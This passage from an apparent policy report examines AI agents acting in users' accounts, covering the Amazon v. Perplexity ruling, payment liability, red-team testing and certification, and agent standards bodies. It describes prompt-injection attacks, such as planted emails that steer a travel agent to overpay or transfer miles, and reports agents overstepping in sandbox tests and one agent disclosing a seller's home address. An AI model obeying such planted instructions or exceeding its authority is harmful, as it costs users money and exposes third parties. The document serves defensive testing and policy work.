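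The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the ban on 4 August. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Judge Smith (2026) reasoned that the statute punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person, and that the Assistant is a tool, so it was the user who accessed Amazon. Courts must also read ambiguous criminal statutes narrowly, and Amazon's reading might have made ordinary customers accomplices to a crime. The court was also unimpressed by the evidence of harm. Only one of the security risks that Amazon's expert listed involved a shopping website, and that website was not Amazon's.

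The ruling is narrow. The court did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, or whether a company with more control over its agent would itself be accessing the site. It added that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* lists facts that might change the outcome, including that the provider's own servers connect to the website, that the provider controls the credentials, or that the agent acts without a specific instruction. At least the first would apply to an AI travel agent that logs in to the airline from its provider's data centre.

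Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, and on 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that data from its own servers contradicted (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Eslinger's *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (2026) reports that on 1 December the trial judge dismissed part of the new complaint but let the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads go forward. The case has not reached a final judgment.

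Both companies have commercial reasons for their positions. Amazon sells its own agentic products. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* quotes a statement in which Perplexity said Amazon's real objection is that agents "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising. Amazon's better argument is that a business should be able to choose its intermediaries. Constantin quotes an Amazon spokesperson who compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which should operate openly and accept a restaurant's refusal. Perplexity's strongest argument is that customers are already entitled to use their accounts, and that choosing which software to use for this should not be a crime.

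The ruling is awkward for security because it favours agents that work inside the user's own browser, where a service is least able to tell the agent from its customer. An agent that connected openly from its provider's servers under its own name would be easier to control but more exposed to liability under the CFAA.

Contract law gives the platform a different remedy. Amazon's message to people who used Muse to shop cited its Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed". This agreement binds the customer, so the platform may also penalize her, for example by closing her account. The agent's provider is bound only if it has separately agreed to terms with the platform.

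Other countries' statutes differ on whose consent is required. In the United Kingdom and Singapore, consent must come from someone entitled to control access to the program or data. For an airline's system, that most naturally means the airline, although a user could argue that she controls access to her own account. Japan's law exempts anyone who has the consent of either the system's administrator or the user whose login it is, so the user's permission appears to be enough.

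The EU has settled the question for payment accounts. Under the Payment Services Directive, a bank must let licensed third parties read a customer's payment account, or start payments from it, if the customer agrees. The bank cannot insist on a contract first. The third party must hold an authorisation or registration, identify itself to the bank every time, and use the data only for the service the customer requested. A provider whose agent did this as a business would probably need that status. This arrangement seems better than either side's position in the Amazon case, because the platform cannot block agents at will and the agent must identify itself. Extending it to every shop and airline would be expensive. A standard could instead require a service that refuses agents to publish the refusal and its reasons in machine-readable form, and require an agent to stop when it meets one.

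### Who pays for a payment the user did not intend

Under payment law, a user's bank or card issuer normally refunds a payment she did not authorise. If she did authorise it, she has to recover the money from somebody else. When an agent makes the payment, it is hard to tell whether she authorised it.

| What happens | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies her card details and buys a ticket | Card issuer refunds; she bears at most 50 euros, barring fraud or gross negligence | Card issuer refunds; she bears at most 50 dollars on a credit card, possibly more on a debit card if she reports late |
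| The agent pays 2,000 euros despite a 600-euro limit | Disputed | She probably bears it on a debit card |
| A planted email makes the agent pay a fraudster | Disputed, with a fair case for a refund | Disputed, with a fair case for a refund |
| The agent buys the wrong date for 410 euros | She bears it, unless the airline or agent provider agrees to refund | The same, apart from a cancellation right on some bookings |
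| The agent gives away 40,000 miles | Outside payment law | Outside payment law |

In the overspending case, a bank in the EU has to prove that the customer authorised the payment, and a record that somebody used her card correctly is not necessarily enough. The bank may argue that giving her credentials to an agent was gross negligence, and if it was, she is liable for the whole loss. But if the bank never asked for strong authentication, she bears none of the loss unless she acted fraudulently.

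Under the official commentary to the US Regulation E, a consumer who gives someone the means and some authority to use her account is fully liable if that person exceeds the authority, unless she has told the bank that the person is no longer authorised. The commentary's examples are family members and colleagues, and it is unclear whether an agent's provider would also count. Even if it didn't, she might still be liable, because a court that followed the Ninth Circuit and treated the agent as her tool would count the payment as her own. A limit she sets only with the agent therefore gives her almost no protection against her bank.

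Prompt injection is different because a criminal caused the payment. US regulators already treat a transfer as unauthorised when a fraudster tricks a consumer into revealing her login and then uses it. The analogy to prompt injection is good but incomplete, because a planted email deceives the agent instead of the user, and the fraudster never holds the login.

When an agent makes an ordinary mistake, such as booking the wrong date, the user has still authorised the purchase, and payment law mostly doesn't address the error. US rules require airlines to hold a fare or allow free cancellation for 24 hours when someone books at least seven days before departure. The EU's 14-day right to withdraw from online purchases excludes passenger transport. The revised EU Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, but it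 compensates for injury, damaged property and lost data, not a wasted fare.

Courts have been reluctant to treat software as a separate party that can be held responsible. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong information from its website's chatbot and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered trades that two parties' programs had made at about 250 times the market price. It looked at what the programmer knew when writing the software, found no mistake that would undo the trades, and held the exchange liable for reversing them. A user whose agent makes a bad but valid purchase can expect to be bound by it.

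That leaves the provider's contract, where a standard can do the most. A standard cannot change who is liable by law, but it can include the requirement "The provider shall refund any payment that exceeds a limit recorded in the user's consent". A provider that adopted this clause in its terms would owe the refund whatever the bank decided. The same clause could cover the 40,000 miles, which no payment law protects.

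## Testing an agent and certifying the result

A provider that promises to refund overspending needs to know how often its agent overspends. An airline deciding whether to admit the agent also needs to know, and has little reason to rely on the provider's own claim. Both need a test that somebody else could repeat with roughly the same result.

### Stating the claim and fixing the version

A laboratory cannot test the claim "The agent resists prompt injection" because it doesn't specify the agent, the attacks or what counts as failure. A testable claim for the Lisbon trip would be "With a hostile email in the mailbox, the agent pays more than 600 euros, books twice, transfers miles or changes account details in fewer than 1% of trials."

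Part of that claim may not need statistics, because a tester can confirm in a few attempts that the airline's system refuses miles transfers. Only the parts that depend on the model's behaviour need hundreds of trials, so moving a limit from the model into fixed code also reduces the amount of testing needed.

The tester then records what is under test: the model and its version, the standing instructions, the tools, the permissions, the policy rules and the steps that need the user's approval. Certifiers have no common way of doing this, so for now a national standard needs its own list of what to record. BSI's *ISO/IEC NP 26741*, a proposal for an international standard on describing AI systems under assessment, argues that inconsistent descriptions make results hard to compare across certifiers and countries. Voting on whether to start that project closed on 16 July 2026, according to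 the Serbian standards institute's entry for it, *ISO/IEC NP 26741* (ISS, 2026).

### Choosing attacks and ordinary tasks

Many testers run public benchmark datasets or generic attack prompts against a client's system. Alex Leung, co-founder of the testing firm Vulcan, says in The Straits Times' *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) that this is a useful start but not enough, because tests have to fit the application's tools, data and likely attackers. Vulcan sells such testing, but the advice is sound. For the travel agent, the attacks should include a fake notice of a schedule change, a calendar invitation with planted instructions, a hotel web page with hidden text and a colleague's plausible request to cancel the return flight.

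An agent that refuses everything would pass all of these, so the test also needs to include ordinary trips and count how many the agent books correctly. Some of the emails should be genuine airline notices that the agent ought to act on. The test should also include the impossible trip described earlier, where every fare is above the limit.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published a starter kit for testing agents on 14 October 2026. CNA's *Singapore forms task force to strengthen defences against AI-enabled cyber threats* lists the kit's four steps: identify the risks, design realistic tests, analyse the logs, and keep monitoring and re-testing. The kit calls for testing the agent's whole process, including its reasoning and actions, as well as the final result. A travel-booking agent might buy the right ticket but violate least privilege by opening every message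 in the user's mailbox.

The Straits Times' *Singapore launches new tool kit to help firms test AI agents* lists an incident in Canada in which Meta's Muse gave out a Facebook Marketplace seller's home address and arranged for a buyer to turn up there without the seller's knowledge. Muse would have passed a test that only checked whether the item had a buyer.

Testers should use dummy accounts, reset them after every trial, and check the outcome in the airline's records instead of the agent's summary. The accounts should look real because some recent models more often infer that they are being tested.

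### How many trials are enough

If an attack succeeds with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a true success rate of 1%, the chance of 300 straight failures is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A tester who sees no successes in 300 trials can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is at most about 1%. More generally, when every trial fails, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials.

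| Successful attacks | Trials | 95% upper bound on the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 45% |
| 0 | 30 | 9.5% |
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 300 | 1.6% |
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.1% |

A 1% bound on the success rate per email is weak protection because an attacker can send more than one email. If the true rate is 1%, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. To keep that chance below 5%, the rate per email has to be about 0.05%, and showing that takes roughly 5,800 trials without a successful attack. This is another reason to protect the miles with a fixed rule.

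Requiring a perfect score would also fail many good agents. An agent with a true attack success rate of 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% limit, would fail a "zero in 300" test about 45% of the time. A pass mark of at most four successful attacks in 1,000 trials works better, because that agent would pass about 95% of the time and an agent with a 1% rate would pass less than 3% of the time. A standard should fix both the number of trials and the pass mark, and require the provider to report every run. Otherwise, a provider whose agent has a 1% rate could take the 300-trial test twenty times without disclosing the failures, and would have a 63% chance of passing at least once.

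This assumes that the trials are independent and that the test attacks resemble real ones. If a tester sends ten different emails thirty times each and the wording of the email decides the outcome, the evidence from those 300 trials is closer to that from ten trials, with an upper bound of 26%.

Both figures are optimistic because attackers adapt. The 1% bound applies only to the tester's mix of attacks, and an attacker can use others. In the government tests described earlier, attacks written for the particular agent worked far more often than known ones. The 63% assumes that the hundredth email is no better than the first, but a real attacker rewrites after each failure. An attacker can also sign up for the same travel agent, practise on his own account, and send the victim only the email that worked.

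The chance of a successful attack can also rise more slowly with repeated attempts than the formula predicts, because some scenarios resist almost every attack. Single attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one success would be nearly certain within 30 attempts, yet the success rate after 200 was 78.6%. A test report should therefore give results for each scenario as well as the average. It should also state how many hours and attempts the attackers had, and whether they could study the agent beforehand.

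Standards bodies are developing common methods for testing AI systems. The technical specification ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 (2025) describes general testing techniques. Singapore has proposed another part of that series, 42119-8, on benchmarking and red teaming (testing by simulated attack) for generative AI. According to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*, the proposal aims to make results easier to reproduce and compare.

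### Management certificates, product certificates and test reports

A provider may show an airline any of the following, and each supports a different conclusion.

| Document | What the assessor examined | What it shows about the travel agent | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | How the provider manages AI: policies, roles, risk controls | The provider has a process for deciding what the agent may do | Whether the agent stops at 600 euros |
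| ISO/IEC 27001 certificate | How the provider manages information security | The provider has a process for protecting things like stored tokens | Whether a hostile email can steer the agent |
| Product certificate | A named version, against stated requirements | That version met them at the time | Later versions, and uses outside the certificate's scope |
| Test report | The results of particular trials | How often those attacks worked | Whether that is good enough, which the airline must judge |

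According to Sartoretto's *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* (2025), ISO/IEC 42001 applies to an organisation's management of AI "instead of assessing a single tool". Its auditors interview staff, observe processes and sample records. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation board, reproduces the rules for these audits. Every certificate must state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services, and the certifier may not let its mark appear on a product. A travel app that displayed an ISO/IEC 42001 logo as though the program itself had passed would break its certifier's rules.

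The certificate lasts three years, with an audit at least once a year. The certified company must report changes that could affect its management system "without delay". The examples in the rules are new owners, key staff, sites or scope, and major changes to processes, but not a new model. The company can withhold source code and raw data from the auditors. The certifier must then decide whether it can still audit properly, and refuse to start if it cannot.

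Product certification assesses the agent itself, but little of it fits agents yet. The obvious international framework is ISO/IEC 15408, known as the Common Criteria, whose certificates many countries recognise under a mutual agreement. Its committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3, asked for a first working draft on evaluating AI functions by June 2026 (*2026-03 Nuremberg WG3 Recommendation*, 2026), so drafters cannot cite the result soon.

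The British Standards Institution (BSI), which both writes standards and certifies, launched three services in October 2026 that go beyond management systems, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*. One is for biometric systems that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk, so it doesn't apply to the travel agent. Another certifies how well a company controls the risks of one specific AI product. The third tests the performance of finished applications built on language models, and can measure qualities such as correctness, factual consistency, toxicity and the quality of summaries. None of these measures would reveal that an agent had spent 2,000 euros on a booking it made accurately and politely.

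### Who vouches for the assessors

Certifiers and laboratories also need vetting, which accreditation provides. ISO/IEC's *High-level framework and guidance for the development of conformity assessment schemes* (2024), an early working draft of a standard now numbered ISO/IEC 42007, lists ISO/IEC 17025 as the standard for testing laboratories, ISO/IEC 17065 for product certifiers, and ISO/IEC 17021-1 for management-system certifiers. ISO/IEC 42006 adds rules for certifiers that audit AI management systems, including a ban on selling AI consulting to the companies they certify.

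National accreditation bodies check the assessors against these standards, and check each other through peer evaluation. Since 1 January 2026 they have worked through a single organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, which replaced separate bodies for laboratories and certifiers. IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organisations* (2026) says the recognition arrangement among the new organisation's members covers everything the two older ones did. This arrangement would let Japan accept a Canadian laboratory's report on the travel agent.

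The 2024 draft also accepts a self-declaration of competence from every kind of assessor. A standard that asks only for "a competent laboratory" could therefore end up with one that has merely declared itself competent. To close this loophole, the standard should require accreditation by a member of the international arrangement.

Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, an IMDA subsidiary, accredits testing firms for one year, and only for the kinds of testing each firm has shown it can do. The first five were AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC, Resaro and Vulcan, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *我国推AI代理测试指南助企业识别风险 五家测试公司获认证*. Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, announced the accreditation programme in May. The Straits Times reported then that testers would be judged against guidelines such as IMDA's kit for applications built on language models. IMDA had not yet published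 its kit for agents, so a travel company hiring one of the five should ask whether the firm's accreditation covers agents.

### The ISO/IEC guide to building a scheme

ISO/IEC 42007 will guide anyone setting up a certification scheme for AI systems. In October 2024, SC 42, the ISO/IEC committee on AI, approved a joint group with CASCO, ISO's committee on conformity assessment, to work on it (*Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary*, 2024). A full draft followed in August 2026, and DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 42007* (2026) gives 3 November as the German comment deadline. Germany's accreditation body, DAkkS, expects publication in late 2027.

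The 2024 draft contains only guidance, with no binding "shall" clauses. The scheme owner chooses which systems to cover, which properties to assess, and which requirements and methods to use. There are more than twenty properties, including security, robustness and traceability. A requirement that an agent stop at its user's limit still has to be written.

A certificate should state the exact system, the requirements and their dates, the intended and excluded uses, the expiry date, and the date by which the next assessment is due. For the travel-booking agent, the entry for the system and its uses might read "version 4.2, for booking flights up to 1,000 euros from a personal account, not for accounts shared by an office".

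The drafters recorded a dispute about whether to combine product and management certificates. Supporters thought the pair would give the strongest assurance. One critic replied that under a management standard a company sets its own objectives and assesses its own risks, and may aim lower than others would accept. This criticism holds for a management certificate alone, since a provider could decide that a 5% attack success rate is tolerable, document the decision properly and pass. Combining the two still makes sense for agents, because the product certificate covers the version the laboratory tested and the management certificate gives some evidence about the process that will produce the next one.

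### A certificate written for agents

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched AIUC-1, a certificate specifically for AI agents, in 2025. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* describes more than 50 controls in six domains, which map to threat lists including OWASP's. An outside firm audits the provider every year, and AIUC runs technical tests every quarter. The certificate is valid for 12 months, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page by Fin, which sells customer-service agents. BSI now audits operational controls for the scheme, and the Cloud Security Alliance lets companies show the mark in its public registry.

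AIUC-1 is more relevant to account access than ISO/IEC 42001 because it covers prompt injection and unauthorised actions. But it does not define "AI agent", so the provider decides which agent, tools and data to submit. A travel company could certify a tool that only searches fares and let customers assume that the certificate also covers the tool that makes payments.

Zeltser is more concerned that AIUC writes the framework, approves the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. No external accreditation body is involved. He compares AIUC to the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 crisis. AIUC's founders answer that lax testing would cost them money, because they would have to pay for losses on the agents they certified.

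That is a real incentive that most certifiers lack, but it covers only losses somebody can claim under the policy, which may well exclude a user's 40,000 miles or an airline's cost of sorting out the dispute. A standard could accept AIUC-1 test results as evidence without accepting the certificate as proof of compliance. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results, since the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

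### Certificates that outlive the model

The most serious objection to certifying agents is that the certificate remains in force when the provider replaces the model. Consecutive versions can behave very differently. In the sandbox tests described earlier, Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 overstepped far less often than Mythos 5.1, but the next change may not be an improvement. This problem came up early in the drafting of ISO/IEC 42007. A 2024 note on updates begins "Not sure how to tackle this" and raises the question of how far a patch can go before the certified system becomes a different one.

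One option is to monitor the agent continuously, as Singapore's kit recommends. Monitoring catches faults that show up in everyday use, such as a new model booking the wrong dates. It is weak evidence of how well the agent resists attacks, because 100,000 bookings without a hostile email don't show how the agent would respond to one.

Another approach is to define in advance which changes require which tests. These can include changes made by someone other than the agent's provider. If the airline adds miles transfers to its "manage bookings" permission, every agent with that permission immediately becomes more dangerous.

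| Event | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New model version or new standing instructions | All attacks and all ordinary tasks |
| New tool, or a new source of text the agent reads | Attacks that arrive through it, plus complete trips |
| Wider permissions, such as a higher spending limit | The fixed limits, plus attacks aimed at the new permission |
| The airline changes what a permission covers | What the agent's existing token now allows |
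| A serious incident or a newly published attack | That attack, adapted to this agent |
| Three months without any of these | Fresh attacks written since the last test |

This is affordable if the work is divided. Once the dummy accounts exist, a provider can rerun 1,000 automated trials before every release. Human attackers cost much more, so an independent laboratory could bring them in every quarter and after a change of model. It could keep their attacks secret from the provider so that nobody can train the agent to pass. The certificate should name the model version and lapse if the provider releases a new one without running the tests on it. The provider also has to notice changes made by its own suppliers. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers* tells auditors to ask how a company maintains assurance when its model provider updates or retrains the model.

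The most far-reaching reply is to certify the enforcement layer instead of the model. In November 2026 the British company FIOR announced an assessment of its AI Gateway, which checks an agent's identity and permissions before any action runs. Biometric Update's *FIOR AI agent gateway receives UK cyber resilience assessment* reports that, according to FIOR, the security firm NCC Group evaluated 72 claims using a method from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and found no unmet claims and one area of doubt, about accessibility. Such a result still applies after a change of model, because the gateway refuses an unauthorized miles transfer whichever model proposed it.

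Certifying the gateway also has limits. The assessment covers version 26.2, so the gateway's updates raise the same question, though a program that follows fixed rules is much easier to re-check than a model. A certified gateway can also enforce bad rules, such as a travel company's rule allowing miles transfers. And no gateway prevents harm from actions its rules permit, such as choosing a poor fare.

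A standard should therefore call for two kinds of evidence. The enforcement layer could have a certificate that lasts a year or more, along with a quick check of the rules in each installation. Evidence of the model's own resistance should be a dated test report that expires when the model changes.

### Whether certificates predict security

The evidence on certification from older fields is mixed. The economist Benjamin Edelman reported in 2011 that websites carrying the TRUSTe privacy seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The certifier verified little, and dubious sites had the most to gain from a seal. In September 2013 an assessor certified the retailer Target as meeting the payment card industry's security standard. About two months later, attackers began stealing the details of some 40 million cards from its shops.

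Cyber Essentials, a British certificate for five basic technical controls, seems a better model for agents than a seal that checks very little. The UK government says that organisations with those controls in place make 92% fewer claims on their cyber insurance. Some of that difference is probably because careful organisations are more likely to apply.

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of incidents at certified and uncertified agents, and AIUC-1 may be too new for one. A survey BSI cites suggests there is demand for certification, with 67% of business leaders saying they would trust AI tools more if an external organisation had validated them. Strong demand also makes lax certification profitable. A standard could start to provide the missing data by requiring certifiers to publish how many agents they assessed, how many failed, and which certified agents later caused an unauthorised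 payment or account change.

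## Choosing the standards body

A national standard that requires airlines to check an agent's spending limit doesn't bind airlines in other countries. To extend the requirement abroad, a drafter has to take it to a body whose standards other countries and companies follow. At least nine such bodies now have some claim to set standards for AI agents.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint committee on information technology, JTC 1. Its subcommittee SC 42 writes AI standards and SC 27 writes security standards. ITU-T is the standards arm of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, and its Study Group 17 (SG17) handles security. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) writes standards for the web. ETSI, CEN and CENELEC are the three official European standards organisations, and CEN and CENELEC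 have a joint AI committee, JTC 21. The Linux Foundation hosts the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and Agent2Agent.

| Body | Who may take part | Who decides | Usual speed | Price | Legal weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC JTC 1 (SC 42, SC 27) | Experts sent by national standards bodies | National bodies, one vote each | 3 years or more | Sold | High: the usual source for national adoption |
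| ITU-T SG17 | Governments; companies and universities that pay to join | Members by consensus, with governments having the last word on sensitive texts | About 2 years planned | Free | High on paper: a recognised international body, but adoption is voluntary |
| IETF | Anyone, as an individual | Rough consensus, then a steering group | 2 to 5 years | Free | Voluntary, though laws and contracts can cite it |
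| OpenID Foundation | Anyone who signs its contribution agreement | Working group, then a vote of members | 1 to 3 years | Free | Voluntary; some open-banking rules require its specifications |
| FIDO Alliance | Paying members | Members and their board | 1 to 3 years | Free | Voluntary; contracts can make it binding |
| W3C | Member organisations; anyone in its community groups | Working group consensus, then member review | Several years | Free | Voluntary; accessibility laws cite its work |
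| ETSI | Paying members, many of them companies | Members, or national bodies for standards that support EU law | 1 to 3 years | Free | High in the EU: can write harmonised standards |
| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | Experts sent by European national bodies | National bodies, by weighted vote | About 3 years | Sold | High in the EU: writes the AI Act's harmonised standards |
| Linux Foundation projects (MCP, Agent2Agent) | Anyone can propose a change | The project's maintainers | Months | Free | None of its own |

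The speed of standards work varies a lot within one body. OAuth 2.1 has been a working-group draft at the IETF since 2020, while the MCP project released four versions in its first year.

Whether a body counts as international, shown in the last column, depends on whose rules apply. EU law recognises only ISO, IEC and ITU. The WTO agreement doesn't list any bodies, and the United States has long argued that any body with open, consensus-based procedures qualifies, which would include the IETF. Drafters who want European governments to rely on a standard therefore have fewer bodies to choose from than those who mainly want software companies to implement it.

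### How long ISO/IEC 27090 took

ISO/IEC 27090, on security threats to AI systems, is the best available test of how well the formal standards process handles AI. SC 27 began work on it in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared. The draft went out for comment in April 2025 and had reached its final stage by February 2026, as IsecT's *AI security standard at FDIS* noted at the time. It was published in October 2026, according to *ISO/IEC 27090* (2026), a guide by IsecT, a security consultancy that follows the committee's work. The process took about four years, including eight months after the text was nearly fixed.

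The MCP project did not exist when the work began. By the time it ended, Meta had launched Muse and Amazon had blocked it.

ISO's abstract of the standard does not mention agents. The main clauses cover applying information security, the types of compromise, and the mitigations. Annexes map attacks to the system's life cycle, list AI versions of conventional attacks, and cover federated learning (training one model on data that stays in many places). The threats include poisoned training data, stolen models and prompt injection, with about a page on each. The standard therefore covers the planted email that asks for 40,000 miles as an attack on the model, but it has no section on delegation, spending limits, approval or withdrawing an agent's access.

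AgenticRail's *Agentic AI Security Gaps in ISO/IEC 27090* also concludes that agents which carry out a series of actions fall outside the standard's scope. AgenticRail sells a product for that gap, but the standard's outline supports the conclusion. According to IsecT, the standard is also limited to threats that concern the AI system's owner, who is neither the airline nor the user whose miles are gone. The standard is guidance, so no laboratory can certify an agent against it.

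IsecT's *AI security standard 27090* puts the time to prepare, agree and release an ISO standard at "about 3+ years", while AI risks and controls change daily. It adds that ISO keeps improving its standards after the first edition, and that the best ones become stable platforms. That seems right, and it suggests sending ISO requirements such as "The service shall refuse an action outside the limits the user recorded", which will still make sense in 2030, rather than a token format, which probably won't.

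Price is a smaller obstacle, but it matters to a start-up that needs several standards. The German publisher charged at least 76.70 euros for the 46-page draft, ISO/IEC's *Cybersecurity* (2025), and at least 233.60 euros for the final draft, ISO/IEC's *Cybersecurity* (2026).

### What SC 42 and SC 27 have started

ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan* (2025) lists 49 participating countries, 26 observing countries, more than 800 experts and 61 active projects, but little of that work concerns agents. The plan's examples of future work include data management for agents within 12 months and, within 36 months, "identifying potential projects" on human-machine teaming and agents. Since projects must be identified before they can start, a standard from that group would arrive after 2030 on this timetable.

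JTC 1 as a whole was no quicker to take up AI agents. The outcomes ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) highlighted from its May meeting in São Paulo include coordination on the metaverse and further analysis of neuromorphic computing, but none concern agents.

The two subcommittees are more useful for assessing AI systems. SC 42 is working on the testing and certification documents described earlier, and SC 27 is working on evaluating AI functions under the Common Criteria. None of these texts specifies what an agent may do in a user's account.

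### ITU-T's twenty-five items

ITU-T has gone furthest in the other direction. In *LS update of SG17 on Agentic AI*, a letter to the IETF dated 26 June, ITU-T (2026) lists 25 work items on agents. Eight were under way before SG17's June meeting in Geneva and 17 began at it. These bear most closely on account access:

| Item | Subject | Position |
|---|---|---|
| X.S-AIA | Security requirements for AI agents | Under study; planned for March 2027 |
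| X.S-AIAI | Security when an agent invokes other agents and tools | Under study; planned for early 2028 |
| X.dpidm-aAI | Terms and design guidelines for agent identity | In development before June 2026 |
| X.aiidm | A common data model for agent identity | Begun June 2026 |
| XSTR.sem-AIA | Methods for evaluating an agent's security | In development before June 2026; a report |
| XSTR.aam | A signed manifest binding an agent's identity to its declared purpose and scope | Begun June 2026; a report |
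| X.sr-AI | General security requirements for AI systems | Text settled June 2026, awaiting approval |

ITU-T's draft X.S-AIAI, *Security framework and requirements for invocation by AI agent*, deserves the closest look. Its stated aim would cover both the agent's maker and the service that receives the agent's request, such as an airline's booking interface, which few other drafts would. Its summary lists intercepted messages between agents, misused tools and impersonation across organisations as the threats, and criticises existing standards for lacking requirements for everyone involved in a call. The draft names China Mobile, the Chinese research academy CAICT and Ant Group as its supporters.

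X.S-AIA is due sooner but suits the airline less. According to ITU-T's *Security requirements and guidelines for Artificial Intelligence agent*, it sorts threats by what the agent does (perceiving, planning, remembering, acting) and is meant for people who use, develop or operate agents. Its supporters are all Chinese (China Mobile, the industry ministry, vivo and ZTE).

A text whose sponsors all come from one country can still be good, and other members can still change it, but its sponsorship affects whether it will be used. Companies that build login systems in Europe and America have little reason to implement requirements they did not help write. A drafter from either region who dislikes the likely result would do better to send contributions now than to object in 2028.

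Starting an item at SG17 is easy. ITU-T's *Executive Summary* (2026) records that the June meeting accepted 71 of 78 proposed new items, across all security topics, in seven working days. An entry in the work programme is therefore weak evidence that a finished Recommendation (ITU-T's word for a standard) will follow. It is even weaker evidence that anyone will use the Recommendation, because the ITU "sets standards; it does not enforce them" (The Next Web, 2026).

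ITU-T's main advantage is its stronger representation of developing countries. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that 29 of the 42 member-state delegations in June came from World Bank client countries, including all 17 from Sub-Saharan Africa. By comparison, about a third of the 75 national bodies in SC 42 come from developing countries. Governments that will have to let agents into their tax and benefit systems may care more about this representation than about which body has the better engineers.

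### The focus group on trust and identity

SG17 also has a focus group on trust and identity for humans and AI agents, FG-TIDA, which launched in Geneva on 9 July 2026 with the backing of 54 governments. Its first meeting was set for 30 November and 1 December at UNESCO in Paris, followed by meetings in Geneva on 26 and 27 January 2027 and in Dubai in May, according to Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do*. Anyone from an ITU member country can join for free, including drafters whose employers are not ITU members.

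The group writes reports and specifications and hands them to SG17 or another body, as it cannot issue standards itself. Its terms of reference, published by ITU-T, exclude agent protocols, AI governance and the content of national digital identities. The remaining scope is relevant to the Lisbon trip. Suggested topics include the properties a record of delegation should have, how to withdraw trust in an agent, and what payments need, with reference to the work at Mastercard and Visa.

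At a November webinar, the World Bank's Marie Eichholtzer rated how well existing public infrastructure supports the checks a government service would make on an agent. She rated it strong for using a national ID system to check who approved an action, and partial for establishing on whose behalf the agent acts. She described the means of confirming that a particular action falls within the agent's authority as still "to be built".

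The World Bank advises governments not to wait for the standards. A government can pilot one transaction, from granting an agent permission to withdrawing it, and send the results to the focus group, which is asking for one-page use cases from public services. Those results are probably the most useful thing a drafter can contribute, because a clause tested on a real service is harder to dispute than a proposed architecture.

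### The IETF's drafts

Most of the standards that already work for agents come from the IETF, and its current work extends them. The OAuth group's new charter of June 2026 (IETF, *Web Authorization Protocol*, 2026) adds authorisation for automated agents working on behalf of users. This includes agents that act across several organisations, which is the gap in delegation chains described earlier.

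WIMSE, the group for workload identity, has adopted a draft specifically on agents. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how to apply existing standards and defines no new protocol. Its authors work for AWS, OpenAI, Okta and three other companies. The draft now continues under the group's name as the Agent Identity Management System. Its July version was intended as informational, so a national standard could recommend it but should be careful about making it compulsory.

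*Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) builds on that framework for platforms that run many agents for each customer. Carleton, who works for Anthropic, proposes giving every agent an identifier that nobody can reassign. This would help the airline tell apart the two thousand copies of the travel agent.

Anyone can publish a draft through the IETF. A participant at a June meeting of its OAuth group had used Claude to count the drafts on agents and delegation from the previous six months, and found 32, seven of them on the mechanics of delegation alone (IETF, 2026). The minutes include the comment "There's too much for one person to read." Chinese companies write these drafts too, so the IETF is not simply the American counterpart to a Chinese ITU. *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents* (Ni and Liu, 2026) comes from Huawei, and *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu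 et al., 2026) has authors from Alibaba, Cisco and Okta.

IETF drafts expire after six months unless somebody renews them. Companies sometimes advertise a draft as though it were a standard, so it is worth checking whether a working group has adopted it. Only the first of the drafts above has been adopted.

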